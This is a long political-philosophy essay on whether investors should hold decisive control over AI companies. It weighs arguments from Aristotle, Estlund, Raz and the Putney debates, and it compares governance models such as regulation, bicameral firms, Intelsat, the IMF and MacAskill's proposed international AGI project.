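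Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, published in May 2026, applies the doctrine of the universal destination of goods to AI. Under this doctrine, God intended the earth's goods for everyone. People may own private property, but their rights over it are subordinate to that purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Leo's view that AI tends to increase the power of those who already have money, expertise and data. He writes that this raises "serious concerns" in light of the doctrine and the common good. He also warns that control over digital life is passing from governments to profit-seeking companies.

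Noema's *Pope Leo* reads the encyclical as a call to share the wealth from AI universally. It also reports that when the pope introduced the document, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah appeared beside him. Olah's presence shows that Anthropic was willing to listen, but it does not commit the company to giving up any control.

People who do not share the pope's faith need not accept the doctrine, although Locke started from a similar belief that God gave the earth to humanity in common. The doctrine is also clearer about who should benefit than about who should vote. An investor-controlled company could share its gains widely by paying high taxes and selling its services cheaply in poor countries. The concern about accountability challenges investor control more directly, because even a generous owner may be accountable to nobody.

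### What kind of association an AI company is

Aristotle's test requires deciding what an association is for. A furniture company is a partnership for profit, so its largest investor should receive the largest share of the profits. Aristotle's concession to the oligarchs suggests that this investor should also have the largest say in running the company. Investors in AI could argue that the same reasoning applies to their companies.

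Some of those companies claim a purpose besides profit. OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anyone who bought stock in such a company had the chance to know that they were joining an association with a second purpose, so they can't assume that the rules of a partnership formed only for profit apply. Meta and Alphabet are not public benefit corporations, so their investors can more easily say that they joined a partnership for profit.

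But a company should not be able to acquire or escape public responsibilities just by editing its charter. Aristotle writes that things "are defined by their working and power", which suggests looking at what a company does. A company that announces a public purpose may still pursue only profit. If another company promises nothing but comes to decide which hospitals can defend their computers and which workers still have jobs, it has more public power to answer for than the first.

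An AI company still differs from a city in that it has no citizens or courts, and customers can leave it while it has rivals. Aristotle opens the *Politics* by saying that every community aims at some good, and that the political community, which contains all the others, aims at the highest good. This suggests treating an AI company as a partnership within a larger community. Its investors may have a strong claim to decide its own business, such as its budget or choice of chief executive, while the larger community decides what it may do to everyone else. It is less obvious which community that should be when people in almost every country use the same model.

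Lockwood explains that one argument for oligarchy treated property owners as something like shareholders in the political system. Investors make a similar mistake when they treat a claim to run a company as a claim to rule people outside it.

This test doesn't favor founders either, because skill at training models, like wealth, is not a political virtue. The special share that gives Anthropic's founders a majority of the general vote needs as much justification as a similar share for Amazon would.

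### Speed and skill with capital

Many defenders of investor control would argue that investors should be in charge because everyone benefits when they are, not because money deserves power. They would say that investors can act quickly, and that the successful ones have shown, with their own money at stake, that they can tell good projects from bad ones. Delay can do great harm. If AI could find a drug that would save 50,000 lives a year, and a committee held it up for a year, 50,000 people would die who could have been saved.

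Speed does not require investor control, however. Anthropic and Meta have developed AI quickly even though outside investors have little say at either company. The argument is against slow committees, which a founder or a well-run public agency could also avoid. Acting quickly also helps only if the decision is good. A system that can design a drug may be able to design a poison, and a hasty release would make both available sooner.

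Two of Aristotle's distinctions weaken the claim about skill. He thinks ruling a state differs in kind, not just in scale, from managing a household. He also distinguishes acquiring wealth from using it well, as supplying wool differs from weaving it. By this comparison, an investor who is very good at acquiring wealth has not shown any ability to use it well.

That doesn't prove that investors would govern badly, since one person can have both skills. But there is reason to doubt that skill at investing carries over, because investors can do well by finding a few great successes, while people who govern often have to prevent the worst outcome. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten young companies. Nine fail completely, and the tenth returns fifty times the money. The fund has turned $100 million into $500 million, an excellent result. The approach works because the fund cannot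 lose more than $10 million on any one company. If someone approved ten dangerous AI systems in the same way and was wrong about nine, the success of the tenth would not make up for the harm to the victims of the others.

Investors also learn from prices, which reflect what buyers will pay but leave out much of the harm to everyone else. High returns over many years therefore mostly show that an investor can predict what people will buy.

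A defender could appeal to markets instead of individual investors. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people, more than any central planner could gather. This is a powerful argument for letting many people decide where to invest, and it resembles Aristotle's feast. But it doesn't support giving one investor decisive control, because that investor would be in much the same position as the planner.

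Some of what investors know would still be useful. Experienced investors may be good at noticing waste or seeing that a manager's plan depends on wishful thinking. A company with $900 billion of commitments needs people with those skills to oversee its finances, and Aristotle observes that cities in his day required treasurers to own substantial property.

Comparing real investors with ideal governments would also be unfair. Elected officials and independent trustees may know little about AI, and some will have worse judgement than a careful investor. But even the best judgement may not be enough to justify control. The philosopher David Estlund denies that expertise alone gives anyone authority over others.

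## Legitimate authority and control that amounts to rule

Even an investor with excellent judgement would need a reason why other people must accept decisions they had no part in. Most investors would reply that they don't ask anyone to obey, because they own part of a company whose product people are free to refuse. People are free to refuse most products, so anyone who objects to investors' decisive control over AI has to show when directing a product becomes ruling people.

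### Scale, exit and public decisions

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands, and legitimacy as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing those commands because of the process that produced them. A government can have enormous power without having either.

An AI company rarely commands anyone. If Claude refuses to help with a task, for example, the user has no duty to give it up. But a company can decide what people are able to do without giving them orders. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) borrows the philosopher Seth Lazar's phrase "automatic authorities" for systems that largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what options they will face. A screening program, for instance, can deny a job applicant an interview without ordering the applicant to do anything.

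Every business affects other people's options to some extent, but a baker who stops selling rye bread does not rule the neighbourhood. Control over Claude differs partly in scale. Claude operates in dozens of countries, so one change to its behaviour can alter what a great many people can do on the same day. A mistake in the model also reaches everyone who uses it, whereas customers choosing among a thousand independent bakers can usually find one who decided well.

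Another test is whether people can escape the decision. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that many people can hardly avoid the algorithms behind search engines and social media feeds. People have even less choice when employers, lenders or police use AI to assess them, because somebody else picked the system.

A company's control also looks more like rule when the company settles matters that public bodies should decide. It can do this by lobbying, or by becoming so hard to replace that officials have to accommodate it. Abiri (2026) recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the American military kept using Claude in its attacks on Iran in early 2026 after a government-wide ban, because removing the model from classified systems was too difficult.

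None of these tests has an exact threshold. A fast-food chain operates on a huge scale, but its customers can eat elsewhere. The only employer in a remote town leaves people little choice, but affects few of them. The comparison with government is most convincing when a company clearly meets all three tests. In December 2026 several companies sell capable models, so for much of what they do the comparison is still loose. It would become much closer if one company pulled far ahead, or if most employers and public agencies came to rely on the same model.

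Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, doubts that AI creates a new need for democratic approval. As Wielinga and Buijsman report the argument, AI always works as part of some institution that already has the relevant power. A welfare agency could cut off people's benefits before it bought any software, and it needs the same democratic authority afterwards. This seems right about welfare agencies but is less convincing about search engines and social networks, which could not exist without their algorithms, or about a developer that can release a system for any agency, company or criminal to use.

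### Consent

John Locke held that nobody can be subjected to political power without consenting to it. Consent explains much of the authority inside an AI company, whose staff and shareholders agreed to its rules, but it does not explain why an investor is entitled to decide what risks a hospital faces from criminals who use the company's model.

Locke thought that anyone who enjoys a government's protection, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to its authority. An investor could similarly argue that people accept a company's power when they use its free chatbot. In 1748 David Hume compared people who supposedly consent to a government by living under it to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Estlund adds that the point of requiring consent is to let people choose whether to come under an authority, and they cannot choose if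 they can consent without realising it.

Users who accept a company's terms of service agree mainly to pay and to follow rules about use. They do not authorize whoever buys a majority of the company's votes to decide what its models do to people who never accepted the terms.

Critics of investor control cannot rely on consent alone, because most people have never consented to their government. If authority required actual consent, a safety regulator would have no more right than an investor to bind them. Estlund argues that people can come under an authority when it would be wrong for them to refuse consent. In one of his examples, a flight attendant instructs passengers after a plane crash so that they can help the injured. A passenger who refuses to take instructions still has a duty to follow them, because the refusal is wrong.

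Estlund thinks it would likewise be wrong to refuse the authority of a reasonably reliable democracy. Refusing an investor's authority does not seem wrong when elected legislatures can set the rules and give everyone a say. In an AI emergency, people might have a duty to follow whoever knew how to shut the system down. That person would probably be an engineer, and the duty would not depend on how many shares the engineer owned.

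### Raz's service conception

Most consent theories base authority on what people have agreed to. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that authorities should help people do what they already have reason to do. Its main condition, the normal justification thesis, is that people would act on those reasons better by following the authority's directives than by relying on their own judgement.

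A patient taking six medicines, for example, has reason to avoid dangerous combinations and will avoid more of them by following a pharmacist's instructions. The instructions replace the patient's own judgment about what to take, whereas ordinary advice would only be something more to consider. But the pharmacist has no authority over the patient's taxes. Raz also excludes matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, which plausibly include whom to marry.

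Raz's test does not depend on what the authority has paid for, though some investors could pass it on some matters. For example, a founder who has never managed a large debt might do better by following an experienced backer's instructions about borrowing. To have authority over the public when a company releases a model, an investor would have to help members of the public act on their own reasons, such as keeping their families safe. An investor who decides by expected return will do that only when the safe choice is also the profitable one. If the company's safety researchers are excellent judges of a release, the investor has to show that overruling them leads to better decisions.

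Philosophers disagree about whether this test suits politics. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to identify when a democracy has legitimate authority. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter defends Raz against the complaint that he confuses expertise with authority, and accepts that expertise can justify political authority. But Peter adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise, so it remains important that people can hold one another to account. The long-term effects of advanced AI are such an issue, since well-informed people disagree about whether it will make everyone rich or kill everyone.

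*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is meant to make up for other people's unreliable judgement, so it is justified only if obeying the expert does not expose them to very similar problems. But someone who cannot tell whether a model is safe may be equally unable to tell which investor is able to judge its safety.

### Knowing best and being in charge

Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a society should do, but he denies that they may therefore rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

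A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, even though patients defer to doctors' knowledge. A surgeon who knows exactly what is wrong with someone still may not operate on them against their will.

An argument that knowledge gives someone authority therefore needs a further premise. Estlund proposes that any justification for authority must be acceptable from every qualified point of view. Views that are, for example, crazy or vicious don't count as qualified. Suppose one religion is true. Its followers know something important that nobody else does, but they still may not force atheists to live by it, because atheists can doubt it without being crazy or vicious. By the same reasoning, an investor who understood AI better than any government would still lack authority. Reasonable people could doubt that the investor knew best, since a fortune may reflect luck or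 skill at something else.

Caplan replies, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's standard comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. This suspicion has some force, because a great deal depends on exactly which views fail to qualify, and Estlund leaves that open. But Caplan's comparison assumes that someone can accurately claim to know best. In a dispute over AI, several investors, founders and officials will claim this, and the rest of us would have to decide whom to believe before anyone's knowledge could settle it.

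Estlund thinks democracy needs more than fairness to have authority. Flipping a coin between two policies is also fair, because everyone equally lacks influence over the result. Yet hardly anyone would accept laws made that way, so part of democracy's authority must come from a tendency to reach better answers than chance. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares this to a jury trial. A properly conducted trial binds the jailer even when the verdict is wrong, but it would not if juries decided at random.

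A shareholder vote might have some authority of this kind over the company's own business, because shareholders have reason to choose competent managers. But when they vote on whether to release a dangerous model, they are more like jurors who receive a bonus for every acquittal. Democracies can fail Estlund's standard too. He says a system of mostly selfish and uninformed voters would lack the reliability its authority depends on, so a public that knew nothing about AI could not use his theory to justify whatever it decided.

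In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) bases democratic authority on equality. When everyone has had an equal say in making a law, people who disobey it fail to respect the others as equals. On this view, votes in proportion to capital cannot give public decisions the same authority, however well the investors choose. Such votes may still be acceptable for decisions that mainly concern the investors' own money.

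### The Putney debates

English soldiers argued in 1647 about whether only people with property should have political power. Parliament's army had defeated King Charles I, and in October its officers met representatives of the ordinary soldiers at Putney, near London, to discuss a proposed constitution called the *Agreement of the People*. William Clarke, a secretary to the army, took notes. The *Agreement* seemed to give almost every man a vote. At the time, a man needed freehold land worth at least forty shillings a year to vote in a county election.

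Henry Ireton, a senior officer and Oliver Cromwell's son-in-law, objected that nobody should help choose the country's lawmakers without "a permanent fixed interest in this kingdom". He meant landowners and members of corporations that controlled trade. Their livelihoods tied them to the kingdom, while people without property could more easily leave it. Ireton also argued that if natural right gave every man a vote, the same right would let him take any goods he needed. Another officer, Nathaniel Rich, warned that people without a permanent interest outnumbered the rest by five to one and might pass a law making everyone's property equal.

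Colonel Thomas Rainborough answered that "the poorest he that is in England hath a life to live", just as the greatest has, and that a poor man owed no obedience to a government he had no voice in choosing. He said that giving poor men the vote would not abolish property, because God's law already forbade theft. He also used Rich's figures to argue against Ireton's rule, under which, he said, one part of the nation could enslave the other five. Edward Sexby, who spoke for the soldiers, complained that thousands of them had risked their lives for their rights as Englishmen and were now told that they had none because they owned no estates.

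Investors who claim control because they have the most at stake argue much as Ireton did. But modern shareholders do poorly on his test of permanent interest, because shareholders in a listed company can sell their shares in an afternoon, whereas a landowner could not take a farm abroad. A translator with a mortgage and two children at school has a more permanent interest than these shareholders in what AI does to the local economy.

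Rich's warning is harder to dismiss, because a majority can vote to take a minority's property. But courts and compensation rules can protect owners without giving them all the votes. Britain abolished the last property qualifications for male voters in 1918, and when its governments later nationalised the coal mines and the railways, they compensated the owners.

At the Putney debates, even some supporters of a wider vote would have excluded servants and beggars. Maximilian Petty explained that such men depended on the will of others and would be afraid to displease them. Most people would now see this fear as a reason to limit the master's power instead of the servant's vote. A business that cannot operate without one company's model may also be afraid to criticise that company in public.

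### Who should have a say

Rainborough argued that everyone who lives under a government should have a voice in it. Political theorists have also proposed the broader all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that people who use it or live with its consequences should have a say in how developers conceive, train and deploy it.

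Taken literally, the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them gives them a say in far too much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. AI also affects nearly everyone alive, as well as people not yet born, so somebody would have to decide who is affected enough to have a say.

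A narrower version avoids some of these problems. Wielinga and Buijsman use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of domination, which occurs when some people can set the conditions in which others act and those others have no power over them in return. A welfare claimant whose income depends on software that civil servants chose without consulting anyone is in a worse position than a rejected suitor, who is disappointed but still runs his own life. The claimant can reasonably demand some control over those civil servants, though this need not be a vote on every feature of the software. An elected legislature might set limits, or an independent body might hear appeals.

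Having a say may matter to people even when it doesn't change the outcome. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. The algorithm's decisions seemed fairer to people when the groups could discuss and change them, although 80 percent of the groups left them as they were. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. The discussion may simply have convinced people that the division was good, and sharing out goods in a small group is very different from governing AI. Still, the result gives companies reason to doubt that explanations alone will satisfy the public.

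Elmqvist and colleagues draw on methods that Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed in the 1970s, when workers wanted influence over how employers automated their jobs. They concede that community projects can't realistically help train the largest models because of the capital and scale required. They also cite research showing that most projects invite the public in only after developers have made the main design decisions. Capital therefore determines who can build a frontier model, but not necessarily who sets the conditions. Public authorities decide whether anyone may operate a nuclear reactor, for example, even though few towns could build one.

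### From the state to the firm

In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), the American political scientist Robert Dahl argued that "if democracy is justified in governing the state", it must also be justified in governing economic enterprises (quoted in Furendal). Managers, like governments, make rules for other people and punish those who break them. If being subject to a government's decisions entitles people to elect it, then employees seem entitled to elect their managers.

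In *Firms, States, and Democracy*, González-Ricoy (2014) applies this parallel to the claim that only suppliers of capital should have a say in running a firm. Hardly anyone now accepts Ireton's view that only property owners should vote in national elections, so people who accept a similar rule for firms have to identify a relevant difference between firms and states.

Critics of the analogy between firms and states have suggested several differences. A state can use physical force, and its laws reach into almost every part of life, while an employer can usually do no worse than dismiss someone. People also choose their jobs, unlike the state they are born into. In 2016 the political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defended the analogy against six objections, including that firms and states have different purposes, that shareholders have property rights, and that workers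 consent to their jobs and can leave them.

The objection that people can leave is especially important because it also applies to customers. For workers, *Towards a Democratic Economy* (Blog of the APA, 2025) replies that people who quit lose their income, may lose unemployment benefits and may have to move, and that most can only go to another workplace run in the same way. *The Republican Case for Workplace Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) argues that leaving a job always involves some loss, even in a perfect labour market. Contracts and labour law can't remove a manager's discretion, because they can't anticipate every decision.

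Customers can often leave a company more easily than workers can. A company that loses half its customers to a rival has a strong reason to change its behaviour, and citizens seldom have such an easy way to punish their government. This is a good reason to let the owners of ordinary companies run them. But, like the libertarian's reply to Morris Cohen, it applies only while there are rivals, and the ability to leave doesn't help people who were never customers.

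Even if Dahl's argument is right, it gives votes to employees, who in AI may represent everyone else poorly. Many of them own stock in the company, so they can gain from a risky release, as investors can. As Furendal notes, turning AI companies into worker cooperatives would not help the people whose jobs those companies automate.

### Furendal's democratic arguments

Furendal offers two democratic arguments for collective ownership. The more direct one is that decisions about AI need the public's authorisation, which the companies lack because no electorate chose their decision-makers or gave them a mandate. Voters already influence AI through laws and publicly funded research, and many people inside the companies worry about its risks, but Furendal replies that it is not enough for the companies' interests to match the public's. A state-run AI enterprise could have a mandate, or civil society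 groups or public investment funds could have seats on the boards of private companies.

This argument seems to apply to every large company, including makers of cars and medicines, yet most democracies regulate these companies without owning them. Wielinga and Buijsman respond that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, would not mean that voters had decided to let companies replace translators with AI. That is true, but legislators who know that companies are replacing translators and do nothing may have decided to leave the matter to the market. Citizens can disagree with that decision without being ruled by a company.

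Furendal also argues that AI companies could become powerful enough to undermine democracy. Some of this power is visible, as when companies lobby for weaker rules. But governments also know that investment can move abroad, so they may lower taxes or drop regulations before a company complains. If AI came to produce much of a country's income, the owners of AI could have great influence over decisions that formally belonged to voters.

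Redistributing the profits would not remove this influence, since a company that paid high taxes could still threaten to leave. Regulation might not remove it either, because the companies could use their power to weaken the regulations. Furendal therefore finds collective ownership most compelling as a response to concentrated economic and political power.

This is a better argument than the first because it explains why ordinary regulation might fail. It also applies regardless of who owns the company now, to an all-powerful founder as much as to an investor. However, a government too weak to regulate an AI company may also be too weak to take it over. Competition law or limits on lobbying might reduce the companies' power at less risk, at least if governments act early. Furendal acknowledges that where voters do not control the state, a small political elite could abuse "collective" ownership.

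### Objections to public control

Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that broader participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that create injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. Wielinga and Buijsman quote his point that the most marginalised people lack the time, money and connections to take part effectively. For example, a public meeting about a hiring algorithm may attract lobbyists and retired engineers, but not a cleaner whom the algorithm rejected and who has to work at that time.

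*The urban right to AI* (2026) answers the objection about resources by noting that cities already pay to consult residents about roads and other infrastructure. It proposes spending more on consultation where an AI system poses a greater risk, and comparing that spending with the cost of a harmful system. It answers the objection that citizens lack expertise by arguing that residents should decide on aims, constraints and acceptable risks, and leave the technical settings to experts. This division is sensible but can be hard to maintain, because people need some technical understanding to know what risk they are accepting. *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) examines eight common sceptical arguments and judges all of them misconceptions, while accepting that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

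Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This would give investors no more control than mass participation would, and an official in a well-run agency could still overrule them.

Governments can also be too slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements set to apply later. In an essay for Publix, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann describes a common belief that only big technology companies have the know-how, resources and speed to win an AI race against undemocratic rivals. Even if that is true of building AI, it does not follow that companies should decide alone when to deploy it. A rule that takes a legislature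 a long time to write can still let officials act quickly, like the rules stock exchanges use to halt trading after prices fall by a set amount.

Companies may also capture their regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because a few companies with a lot at stake organise better than millions of consumers who each lose a little. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that governments depend on AI companies for their own operations and sometimes for investment and tax revenue. These are good reasons to distrust regulators, but they do little to justify giving investors more power, since the investors' own companies would be the ones capturing the regulators.

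The most serious danger is that a government could gain a monopoly on advanced AI. In February 2026, according to Abiri, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used against foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. If the government had owned Anthropic, it might have had no outside company to persuade.

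Abiri draws a different lesson and argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should depend on legislatures and treaties, not on the courage of one chief executive. These views are compatible. Elected legislators have a better claim than a company to decide what the military may do, but citizens are also safer if officials who exceed their authority meet resistance from people who do not work for them. The case gives little support to investors' claims to control, since investors did not make Anthropic's decision. It supports keeping several independent centres of power, which one investor with decisive control over the leading developer would also threaten.

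A public body could also misuse its power with the voters' approval. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against "homogenizing" democracy, which means trying to discover the majority's true values and then making everyone else live by them. Giving every AI system a single set of values chosen by a majority might do this. Basic rights and a choice between differently designed systems would reduce the danger.

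### Regulation, shared control and public ownership

State ownership is only one of several alternatives to decisive control by investors. These alternatives differ greatly in what they take away from investors.

| Arrangement | Who owns the company | Who runs it | Who can block a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Investors and founders | Its directors, within legal limits | The directors or a public authority |
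| Shared control | Mostly investors and founders | Investors together with staff or public representatives | Any group with a veto |
| Full public ownership | A government or public fund | Managers who answer to the public owner | The public owner, plus any separate regulator |

The arguments about consent and expertise show only that investors lack authority over outsiders. Regulation can address this by limiting what the company does to outsiders, while investors keep their shares and any votes. Dahl's argument supports sharing control with employees. Furendal's argument about concentrated power comes closest to supporting public ownership. The danger of a state monopoly is a strong objection to governments owning every leading developer, but a much weaker one to a safety regulator.

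Ferreras proposes that a company have two chambers, one representing investors and the other workers, and that it act only with a majority in both. *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* identifies gridlock as a risk. Gridlock might be acceptable when releasing a model would be dangerous, because the model would stay unreleased until both chambers agreed. Gridlock would be much worse if a model already in use had a serious flaw and neither chamber would approve the other's repair. Letting each chamber block releases but not urgent repairs would avoid this. The public would still need a third chamber or a regulator to represent it.

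Public ownership also comes in degrees. Furendal mentions publicly funded research on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and prizes for inventions that anyone could then use. A government could also offer its own AI service alongside private ones, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies. Such a fund would give citizens a return but not necessarily control, since shares can be nonvoting, as Amazon's stake in Anthropic is. Furendal also points out that if the United States nationalised its AI companies, Americans might gain power while most of the world's population still had none.

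Companies have tried to make their rules more acceptable without giving up control. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it intends Claude to have. The document does not cover some specialised models, including those Anthropic supplies to the military. Abiri calls it the most sophisticated document of its kind, but objects that it places Anthropic's instructions above everyone else's and that publishing rules does not make a company accountable to the people those rules affect.

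Anthropic had tested a more democratic method in 2023, when about a thousand Americans helped write principles for a model. About half of their version overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on it showed less bias on nine measures and performed equally well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution makes no use of this experiment. The results show that public participation need not make a model worse. But the participants had only the power Anthropic chose to give them, and a sample of Americans cannot authorise rules for users in India or Brazil.

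In the article on regulation, Abiri recommends that AI rules come from institutions the public already recognises, that companies explain them in terms people understand, and that people can challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, meets some of these standards. Abiri argues that the board can improve how Meta uses its power but cannot justify Meta having that power. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among the people subject to power that its holder exercises it rightfully, whereas Estlund defines it morally. Public acceptance is valuable, but a popular investor could be legitimate in Abiri's sense and still have no right to rule.

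Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller first step, in which each company publishes who can halt a system, when that arrangement began, whether anyone has ever used or tested that power, and figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. They observe that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it are in different hands, since companies build and decide, outside evaluators can warn but not stop, and investors mostly reward speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues also reviewed fifty older safeguards, including the power of any one station to hold a rocket launch, and conclude that almost all began as a single rule.

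Publication alone would give outsiders no authority, and Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as only a first step. A contract could then give an outside supervisor the power to stop a release, and a law could later make that power permanent. The supervisor would not need to own shares, and investors could keep their claims on the profits and their votes on who runs the company.

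## Votes in proportion to investment

Governments have several times pooled money for projects that none of them wanted to build alone, and each time they had to agree how many votes a member's money would bring. Some projects gave every member an equal vote, while others guaranteed the largest contributor a majority. Two recent proposals for governing AGI, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, would also give more votes to those who put in more money. Both philosophers argue that powerful governments and investors are unlikely to accept anything much more equal, and neither claims that contributing money makes anyone deserve the votes.

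### Intelsat

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, in 1964. It built the first global network of communications satellites, which reached every continent in 1969. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains that each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. The formula counted long-distance domestic calls as well as international ones, which raised the American share because calls to places like Hawaii and Guam were included.

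The United States held a majority of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5 percent from other members. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members were still deadlocked after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

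The United States could have built a network by itself, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and expected a private network run by AT&T to neglect poor countries. It also needed other governments to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations. The Europeans considered building a rival system but found they lacked the technology. They accepted an American majority partly because all members promised to renegotiate.

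The permanent Intelsat treaty (1971), which took effect in 1973, matched each member's investment share to its share of total satellite use. A member that used the system more had to own and pay for more of it, so votes went mainly to those who depended on the service. This arrangement is closer to the dairy cooperatives Hansmann describes than to a company with outside shareholders. An AI developer organized this way would give most of its votes to large users of its models and very few to a fund that had only bought stock.

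*Article IX*, the treaty's voting rules as copied by Japan's space agency, JAXA, also limits the largest member. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes, and any excess was split equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. Suppose one of 21 governors represented half of all use. The cap would cut that governor's votes from 50 to 40 percent and give each of the others an extra half a percentage point. To pass a substantive decision under the two-thirds rule, the governor would need at least three allies with another 26.7 percent of the votes. The governor could usually block a proposal, but not if at least 18 of the other 20 supported it.

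An assembly in which every country had one vote sat above the board. It decided on amendments to the treaty and heard complaints, but on general policy it could mostly only make recommendations. Members therefore had an equal say over the treaty but not over how the business was run.

The American share kept falling. By the mid-1990s COMSAT, the private company that represented the United States, held 19 percent of Intelsat, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That was still the largest share. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) described Intelsat as a body that the United States "can influence, but not control". The committee wanted Intelsat privatised, and proposed to bar it from selling directly to American customers until that happened. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.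 By then, competition from cables and other satellites had also weakened rich countries' support for it. The United States had lost its majority, but access to its market still gave it a good deal of leverage.

### CERN and the IMF

Member states that contribute more to CERN, the European physics laboratory, do not get more votes. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases contributions on national income but gives each member state one vote. A state can lose its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed the total due for the current year and the year before.

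Countries can accept equal votes more easily at CERN than they would at an AI developer. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so a large contributor loses little when it is outvoted about a particle accelerator. The same country might refuse to accept losing a vote on whether to release an AI system that could help its enemies attack it.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has 191 members by its own count and bases their votes mainly on quotas, the sums they subscribe. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains that a simple majority settles many matters, while major decisions need 70 or 85 percent of the votes. Reuters reporters Lawder and Shalal put the American share at about 16 percent. This lets the United States veto any decision that needs 85 percent, because the other members together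 hold only about 84 percent.

The IMF's formula for calculating quotas does not fully explain the American veto. Boston University researchers found that if the fund redistributed all quotas strictly by the formula, the United States would have 13.99 percent of the votes and no veto. It has kept its extra votes through negotiation. In 2023 the members agreed to raise quotas without changing their distribution, but by March 2026 Congress had still not approved the increase, partly because some Republicans thought later changes would favour China. Intelsat's shares changed with use, whereas the IMF's change only when governments agree, so a country with more votes than the formula would give it has a way to keep them.

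### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes, as a tentative best guess, a treaty organisation modelled on Intelsat. It would develop AGI while its members banned frontier training runs everywhere else. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply.

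The United States would receive 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that refrain from training frontier models without permission, half divided equally among them and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries would vote.

The main reason for the 52 percent is feasibility. The United States leads in AI, and MacAskill thinks it would dominate under the most likely alternatives anyway, so he doubts it would join a project it did not largely control. A majority also lets the United States make decisions quickly. Forethought concedes that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but MacAskill thinks it may be the only way to get any meaningful international control.

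The votes he proposes do not simply follow contribution. Taiwanese factories make chips that nobody else can currently replace, yet he would not make Taiwan a founder, because leaving it out makes China more likely to join.

With 52 percent, the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions include what values to train the AI to have, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, which together cover most of what decisive control means. These decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could veto any of them but would need support to pass one. The other founders' 15 percent would bring it to 67 percent, just over two thirds of the votes.

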